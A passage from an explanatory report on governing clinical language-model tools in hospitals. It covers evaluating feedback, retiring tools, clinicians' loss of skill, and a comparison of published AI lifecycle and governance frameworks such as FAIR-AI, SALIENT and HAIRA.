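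However, a change in the mix of comments is weak evidence that Hyperscribe made fewer errors. If 11 users report errors in both months while other comments rise from three to 26, the share of error reports falls from 79% to 30% without any drop in errors. The study doesn't give the number of visits that the comments cover, so readers can't calculate an error rate. The comments also came from early adopters, who may not be typical users. The cause of the change is also uncertain, because the version name of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is dated September 29, 2025, and Canvas may have changed models during those months as well as correcting prompts.

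The comments were more useful for finding particular faults. Canvas redesigned the recording controls because of them, fixing a problem that no rubric could have revealed. Some reports need lengthy investigation, and the study's examples include one patient's data contaminating another's record for unclear reasons. A single report like that deserves more attention than the monthly percentages. To show improvement, Canvas could have had clinicians read random samples of notes from September and December without telling them which month each note came from.

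### Retiring a system

A hospital should retire a tool if it misses a threshold set during planning, if few people use it, or if another product does the same job better or more cheaply. It may also have to retire a tool because the underlying model is discontinued before a tested replacement is ready, or because nobody will take responsibility for the tool.

Published accounts of withdrawn clinical language models are rare. The clearest concerns Stanford's discharge-summary tool, which was switched off in April 2026 ahead of a similar tool from the EHR vendor. In Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*, the chief information officer of Mahaska Health in Iowa describes dropping isolated AI pilots that were unproven in clinical work or that the EHR vendor Epic was likely to duplicate. He was speaking of AI pilots in general, not language models specifically.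 Duplication was a reason in both cases, so they offer little guidance on withdrawing a tool that has harmed patients.

The invented hospital gives users two months' notice of a planned retirement, and tells them the same day if it withdraws a tool after a serious error. Kellogg and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand who has to know when a model goes offline. For the discharge tool, that includes the doctors who use it, the ward pharmacists, the help desk and the family doctors. The hospital also removes the line stating that software drafted the summary from the template.

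The replacement has to work before the hospital retires the tool, so the hospital trains doctors who have never used the old template and tries the replacement on two wards first.

The hospital then exports the logs, because a family doctor may report a wrong dose a year later. It decides with its lawyers how long to keep the logs. It also keeps the reference set to test any replacement.

The software can still access patients' records after the hospital hides the button that opens it. To retire it, the hospital also stops scheduled jobs, cancels the software's accounts and access keys, closes the vendor's connection and gets proof that the vendor has deleted its copies. Someone should then send a request with the old credentials and confirm that it fails, because a forgotten account could still read records after monitoring ends.

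### Loss of skill as an obstacle to withdrawal

A hospital can switch off a faulty tool safely only if staff can still do the work without it. Kellogg and colleagues warn that language models can erode clinicians' skills, which makes it difficult to take a model offline when its performance drops. They propose requiring professionals to practise high-impact tasks regularly without AI, partly through simulation, which could also reveal the loss of skill early. They acknowledge that this takes time and effort but don't say how much practice clinicians need.

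The invented hospital already switches the discharge tool off for one weekday every three months. This adds about 11 hours of doctors' work a year and produces about 220 unaided summaries to compare with the tool's drafts. But a resident who spends four weeks on a ward has about a 30% chance of being there on a day when the tool is off. It would be better for each resident to write the first five summaries of every rotation unaided, with a senior doctor checking them for missing facts. Since each draft saves three minutes, this would add 15 minutes of work per resident per rotation.

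Switching the tool off during real care so that staff can practise without it is harder to justify when the tool protects patients. If it warns of dangerous doses, for example, switching it off exposes patients to errors it would have caught, so simulated cases are safer for practice.

The results of this practice also affect when the hospital can suspend the tool. Suppose a bad update causes 30% of drafts to omit an essential fact, but 35% of the summaries residents write unaided also omit one. Switching the tool off could then make the summaries worse. The hospital would have to bring in senior doctors or pharmacists to check them, and it needs to know this before it has to suspend the tool.

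## Where published lifecycle frameworks agree and differ

International bodies, researchers and health systems have published dozens of voluntary frameworks for bringing AI into healthcare, so a hospital doesn't have to work out its procedures from scratch. The frameworks recommend much the same work but divide it into different stages, which can affect who tests a tool and whether anyone reviews a change to it.

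### Nine frameworks side by side

The National Academy of Medicine's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025) lists five stages. The academy compared them with earlier lists, including seven stages from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and seven steps it credits to Salwei and Carayon (2022). The Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Guide* (2024), a draft issued for public comment, has six stages. The coalition also wrote guidance with the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) summarises that guidance by theme.

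Two frameworks treat the introduction of AI as a series of studies. In *Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI*, Van der Vegt, Scott and colleagues (2023) built the SALIENT framework around the reporting standards for clinical AI research. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) modelled their phases on drug trials. The phases of the later four-phase framework mentioned in connection with pilots are also modelled on drug trials.

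Health systems wrote the last two frameworks for their own use. *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* (Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at Advocate Health, a large system in the southeastern and midwestern United States. Stanford set up its Responsible AI Lifecycle in 2023. According to Shah and colleagues, it covers risk tiers, the FURM assessment and later monitoring.

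| Framework | Stages, steps or themes | Model updates | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academy of Medicine | Design; data management; development; implementation; maintenance | Part of maintenance | Part of maintenance |
| OECD | Plan and design; collect and process data; build or adapt the model; test and validate; deploy; operate and monitor; retire | No separate stage | A stage of its own |
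| Salwei and Carayon | Identify or reassess needs; describe the workflow; define the target state; acquire or develop; implement; monitor; maintain, update or de-implement | Named in the last step | Named in the last step |
| Coalition for Health AI guide | Define the problem and plan; design; engineer; assess; pilot; deploy and monitor | No separate stage | No separate stage |
| Coalition and Joint Commission guidance | Risk-based management; multidisciplinary governance; accountability; data protection; openness with patients; monitoring | Not a separate theme | Not a separate theme |
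| Park and colleagues | Discovery; safety and dosage; efficacy and side effects; therapeutic efficacy; safety and effectiveness | No separate phase | No separate phase |
| FAIR-AI | Intake; low-risk screen; in-depth review if needed; risk category; plan for safe use | Owner's periodic statement | No separate step |
| SALIENT | Definition; retrospective study; silent trial; pilot trial; large trial or rollout | Update tasks for the model, data and interface | Mentioned under quality and safety |
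| Stanford | Propose; evaluate; validate; monitor | ChatEHR staff retest fixed tasks | FURM monitoring plans may cover it |

### What they agree on

Most frameworks recommend that organisations start by identifying a need, test the tool, monitor it and assign responsibility for it. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 governance frameworks and counted how many included each process. Fourteen included identifying a need, 18 included validation or evaluation, and 16 included maintenance and monitoring. All 19 recommended a multidisciplinary body to oversee AI.

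The frameworks agree less on the details. None of the 19 in the review provides a tool for assessing need, although FURM, which the review did not include, assesses need with simulations and financial estimates. The frameworks also assign roles so differently that Alami and colleagues could not combine the roles into a single list. They broadly support naming an accountable person but agree little on who that should be.

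FAIR-AI lets a hospital skip local testing if there is strong evidence from elsewhere, or if the tool's original setting closely resembles the hospital. Otherwise the tool counts as high risk. The exception may suit some imaging software, the example Wells and colleagues give. It is harder to justify for a summarising tool, because note templates and writing habits differ between hospitals.

The frameworks are also not fully independent of one another, because some share sources and contributors. Van der Vegt and colleagues revised SALIENT using 247 stages, themes and smaller elements from 20 earlier frameworks. Armando Bedoya, who led the paper on Duke's framework for prediction models, contributed to the Coalition for Health AI's guide, as did Megan Salwei and Anton van der Vegt. Alison Callahan, first author of the FURM paper, was one of the guide's principal writers. When frameworks share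 contributors, their agreement shows what experts in the field believe, but it isn't separate evidence that the advice works.

### Data collection and validation

The National Academy of Medicine and the OECD both make data collection a separate stage before model development. This order suits an organisation that trains its own model. A hospital that buys a language model has no training data to collect, but it still has to gather test cases, connect live feeds and check them again when someone redesigns a note template.

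SALIENT fits this work better because it has the team develop the data pipeline alongside the model, the user interface and the clinical workflow. Stored records are enough for the retrospective study, but the pipeline must deliver live or nearly live data by the silent trial. A hospital that considered its data work finished before then could miss a fault like the one in Brussels, where an indexing error hid some pathology results from the assistant.

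The frameworks also differ in where they place validation. The academy includes testing in development and adds acceptance testing during implementation. The OECD gives validation its own stage, the coalition has separate stages for assessment and piloting, and four of SALIENT's five stages are studies. Salwei and Carayon's steps go directly from acquiring a system to implementing it.

Whether validation is a separate stage or part of development can determine who tests a tool that a hospital buys, though the difference may be only one of labels when the hospital builds its own. If validation is part of development and the vendor developed the tool, the hospital may accept the vendor's results as the validation. The academy partly guards against this by including procurement and local adaptation in its development stage, which continues until the system meets the goals set during planning.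 Still, a separate validation stage makes it easier to notice when local testing is missing.

### Gates, loops and the intended reader

In drug development, a product usually has to succeed in one phase before it enters the next, and its formula then stays the same. A language model may be replaced within two years, so its approval can't be permanent. Salwei and Carayon's steps allow for this because the last step can lead back to reassessing the need. But such a loop can let the work continue indefinitely without anyone having to decide whether to stop.

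Hospitals can combine the two approaches by sending each important change back through a gate. Canvas Medical does this with Hyperscribe, where each change must pass controlled tests before release. Stanford presented ChatEHR's pilot results to its executive leaders in August 2025 and needed their permission to open the tool to the whole organisation.

A framework's intended readers also affect how useful it is to a hospital. *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, a field study in a heart and chest surgery intensive care unit, compares several frameworks by audience. It lists British Standard BS30440 as written for developers and FAIR-AI for health systems. The Coalition for Health AI wrote its guide for everyone from developers to patients, so a hospital buying an AI scribe has to work out which advice applies to the vendor.

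The coalition acknowledges this problem. Its editors plan to specify who is responsible for each action and to start products developed elsewhere at the fourth stage, assessment. That would spare buyers engineering advice they can't use. But buyers should still complete the first stage, because they need to define the problem as much as developers do.

### Retirement and open-ended use

Only the OECD makes retirement a separate stage. The academy includes retirement in maintenance and gives reasons to withdraw a system, such as poor performance or lack of need, but its definition has no procedure for doing so. SALIENT mentions retiring models when the data change and agreeing on accuracy thresholds for recalling them. Retirement isn't among the six main processes that Alami and colleagues found in 19 frameworks. A hospital therefore has to write its own instructions for closing accounts,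 keeping logs and restoring the old way of working.

Open-ended use fits poorly into most of the frameworks. SALIENT defines AI as programs that learn from data and make predictions, and one of its first tasks is to choose the "predictors", the measurements that go into the model. A chat window has no fixed set of predictors. FAIR-AI requires a clearly outlined intended use, and the tool's owner must regularly confirm that people still use it that way. For a chat window, the owner would have to examine what users type to confirm this.

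One of the six worked examples in the coalition's guide is a generative tool for searching patient records. Stanford's experience is more useful because it comes from ChatEHR, a chat system in daily use. Shah and colleagues at Stanford recommend repeatedly comparing the tasks in the system's logs with those the benchmarks cover. This is a method for ChatEHR, not a published rule of the Responsible AI Lifecycle.

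### One model change under two frameworks

Suppose the vendor of the invented hospital's discharge tool replaces the underlying model. As in the earlier example, the new model leaves an essential fact out of fewer drafts overall, but out of more drafts for patients who moved between wards. The hospital doesn't know this yet, and its next step depends on which framework it follows.

Under FAIR-AI, the tool's owner periodically confirms five things:

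- staff still use the tool for its approved purpose
- the data and workflows have not changed substantially
- the tool delivers the expected benefit
- nobody has identified unforeseen risks
- new regulations raise no concerns.

None of these items mentions the model. The owner could honestly sign the statement, because most drafts have improved and nobody has complained. If the original review identified model changes as a risk, the owner must also evaluate that risk. For generative AI, Wells and colleagues suggest user feedback as one way to do this, but feedback tends to miss omissions.

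SALIENT requires the team to have a process for updating the model and to report how updated versions perform. The team also has to define groups of patients and report results for each group. A team that did this for the discharge tool would compare the models on stored cases and could find the problem before any doctor saw a draft.

| Decision | FAIR-AI | SALIENT |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the review | The next periodic statement, unless the plan covers model changes | The update |
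| What evidence the hospital needs | The owner's confirmation, perhaps with user feedback or a new test | Test results for the new version, including groups of patients |
| Who decides about the mixed result | A governance committee, if someone finds it | The project's own governance group |
| What the options are | Continue under high-risk conditions, run a pilot or study, or stop | No fixed options |

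If the statement is due every six months and the vendor changes the model one month after a statement, the next one is five months away. At the rate in the earlier example, about 250 more patients who moved between wards would get incomplete drafts in that time. SALIENT would probably prevent this, but it has no pass mark and no rule for a model that helps most patients and harms some. FAIR-AI handles such a model better once someone has the results, because a tool without evidence of good performance in all key groups counts as high risk and goes to the committee.

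The hospital could use FAIR-AI's committee and add a sixth item to the owner's statement: "The model is the version we tested." It would also retest the model as soon as the vendor sent a notice. SALIENT's update tasks also need adapting because they include managing the model's code, which only the vendor can do for a bought product. The hospital's part is to test the new version and decide whether to accept it.

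### The review of 35 frameworks and its maturity model

Hussein and colleagues looked for frameworks that hospitals with different resources could use. They report reviewing 35 in the abstract but describe 29 documents in the results. Their search covered publications from 2019 to 2024, so it missed more recent work on language models.

The review divides AI governance into seven areas: organisational structure, defining the problem, evaluating outside products, developing models, validation, deployment, and monitoring. Only two of the 29 documents covered all seven: Duke's framework for prediction models, which governed 52 models when its authors described it, and a checklist called OPTICA. Only six covered evaluating outside products, the area that matters most to a hospital that buys its tools.

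These counts are approximate. The review lists SALIENT as covering only one area, although SALIENT also has tasks for defining the problem and for validating, deploying and monitoring the model. The low count for outside products is still plausible, because the text of the review also describes them as a neglected subject.

Hussein and colleagues used these documents to develop the Healthcare AI Governance Readiness Assessment (HAIRA), a maturity model, which describes levels of capability that an organisation can use to judge its current level and what to improve next.

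| Level | Intended for | How the organisation works |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Small practices starting to use AI | Relies on vendors' claims and basic acceptance tests; learns of problems from users |
| 2. Defined | The "ideal minimum" for systems with AI in use | Has a basic committee, written criteria for choosing products and regular reviews |
| 3. Established | Community and regional health systems | Validates products independently, checks for bias and monitors against thresholds |
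| 4. Advanced | Major academic centres | Has an executive for AI, develops its own tools and monitors them in real time |
| 5. Leading | Top academic and research institutions | Runs studies across several centres and helps set standards for others |

An organisation's level is that of its weakest area. This rule makes sense because an excellent committee can't make up for missing monitoring. A health system can also rate departments separately, so its radiology department might be at Level 4 while the organisation as a whole is at Level 2.

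The invented hospital meets the three conditions that Hussein and colleagues use to illustrate Level 3: people with authority to decide, local test results for groups of patients, and monitoring with a way to report harm. But the full description of Level 3 also includes a data science team and research capabilities, which the hospital lacks. It could call itself Level 2 or Level 3 depending on which description it used, so the individual requirements are more informative than the overall score.

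Level 1 is a more serious problem because it limits organisations to validated commercial products with clear regulatory approval. According to the government's 2026 account, the FDA had authorised no generative AI devices, so a literal reading of HAIRA would bar small US practices at Level 1 from using AI scribes or summarising tools. A practice that ignored the approval requirement would be relying mainly on the vendor's claims.

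### Criticisms and replies

**Many frameworks are too abstract.** The Coalition for Health AI cites more than 200 sets of AI guidelines worldwide and says most never turn principles into everyday practice. Alami and colleagues scored the 19 frameworks they reviewed from 1 to 7 on how well they covered practical matters such as resources and barriers, and 17 scored 3 or less. The review's "high quality" label is also relative, because the reviewers divided the frameworks into thirds, and an overall score of 53% was enough to qualify.

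Wells and colleagues' framework, FAIR-AI, screens each proposal with ten specific questions, and only a proposal that raises a concern gets an in-depth review. About half of the tools Advocate Health has reviewed were low risk. The screening saves experts' time, but fixed questions can produce odd results. One question classifies a tool as high risk if its workings are a "black box" and it could cause more than minor harm. FAIR-AI's definition of a black box includes deep learning models too complex to understand, which covers every large language model.

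Under that question, a tool that summarises records for clinicians would go to the full committee even if they checked its output carefully. The extra scrutiny is reasonable for discharge summaries, but if every scribe and chart-summary tool also goes to the committee, its members will have less time for the most dangerous proposals.

The process that Wells and colleagues propose is too expensive for small hospitals. They concede that it takes considerable time and money, and suggest that smaller systems form regional partnerships to review high-risk tools. A hospital could also rely on another organisation's evaluation, but they warn that this could introduce bias and conflicts of interest. HAIRA sets lower expectations for organisations with fewer resources. This makes the process affordable, but a wrong dose is equally dangerous in a hospital of any size.

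Canvas Medical spent $25,334 on computing to build and run the tests for Hyperscribe's seven versions, on top of the clinicians' time. A vendor can spread these costs over all its customers, but a hospital would have to pay them alone. Sharing test materials and results through a partnership therefore seems better than lowering the standard, as long as local checks continue.

The criticism that these frameworks were made for predictive models applies most clearly to SALIENT, which uses predictors and prediction metrics. Wells and colleagues also say that traditional validation standards are often impossible to apply to generative AI. They plan to add newer guidance on language models but expect this to take time. The academy discusses predictive and generative AI together, so its stages apply widely but leave out details that a hospital needs.

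Ko (2026) suggests governing predictive models and generative tools by the same principles but with different controls. For a predictive model, the team defines what the model predicts and how far ahead, then manages thresholds, drift and the number of alerts. For a generative tool, the team sets the limits of the task, traces statements to their sources, manages versions and restricts what the software may write into the record. This seems right, because defining a need, assigning an owner and running the tool silently are useful for both kinds of AI, while a risk-score threshold does not help evaluate a discharge summary.

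**Little evidence of better outcomes.** Hussein and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is limited on whether frameworks reduce harm or improve care. Van der Vegt and colleagues cite their companion study, *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, in which SALIENT covered all the stages and components of the published sepsis projects they examined. This shows that the framework describes such projects well, but not that following it makes them safer. Likewise, the 52 models in Duke's programme show that a health system can apply its framework widely, but not that doing so improves outcomes.

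Shah and colleagues at Canvas Medical criticise both FAIR-AI and the review by Hussein and colleagues for lacking data from governance in practice. They provide such data for Hyperscribe but had no comparison product developed without their framework, so the data can't show how much the framework helped. Evidence from other language-model projects is also scarce. Only nine of the 78 studies that Ferreira and Rosa reviewed described any monitoring after deployment.

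Hussein and colleagues recommend randomised trials that compare frameworks, using electronic records to keep the trials quick. They admit that such trials would be hard to run in complex organisations while the technology keeps changing. Testing one rule at a time would be easier. For example, a health system with 60 low-risk tools could retest a randomly chosen 30 after every model change and rely on statements from the owners of the other 30 every six months. Independent reviewers would check samples from all 60, and the health system could compare how long faults lasted and how much staff time was needed under each rule.
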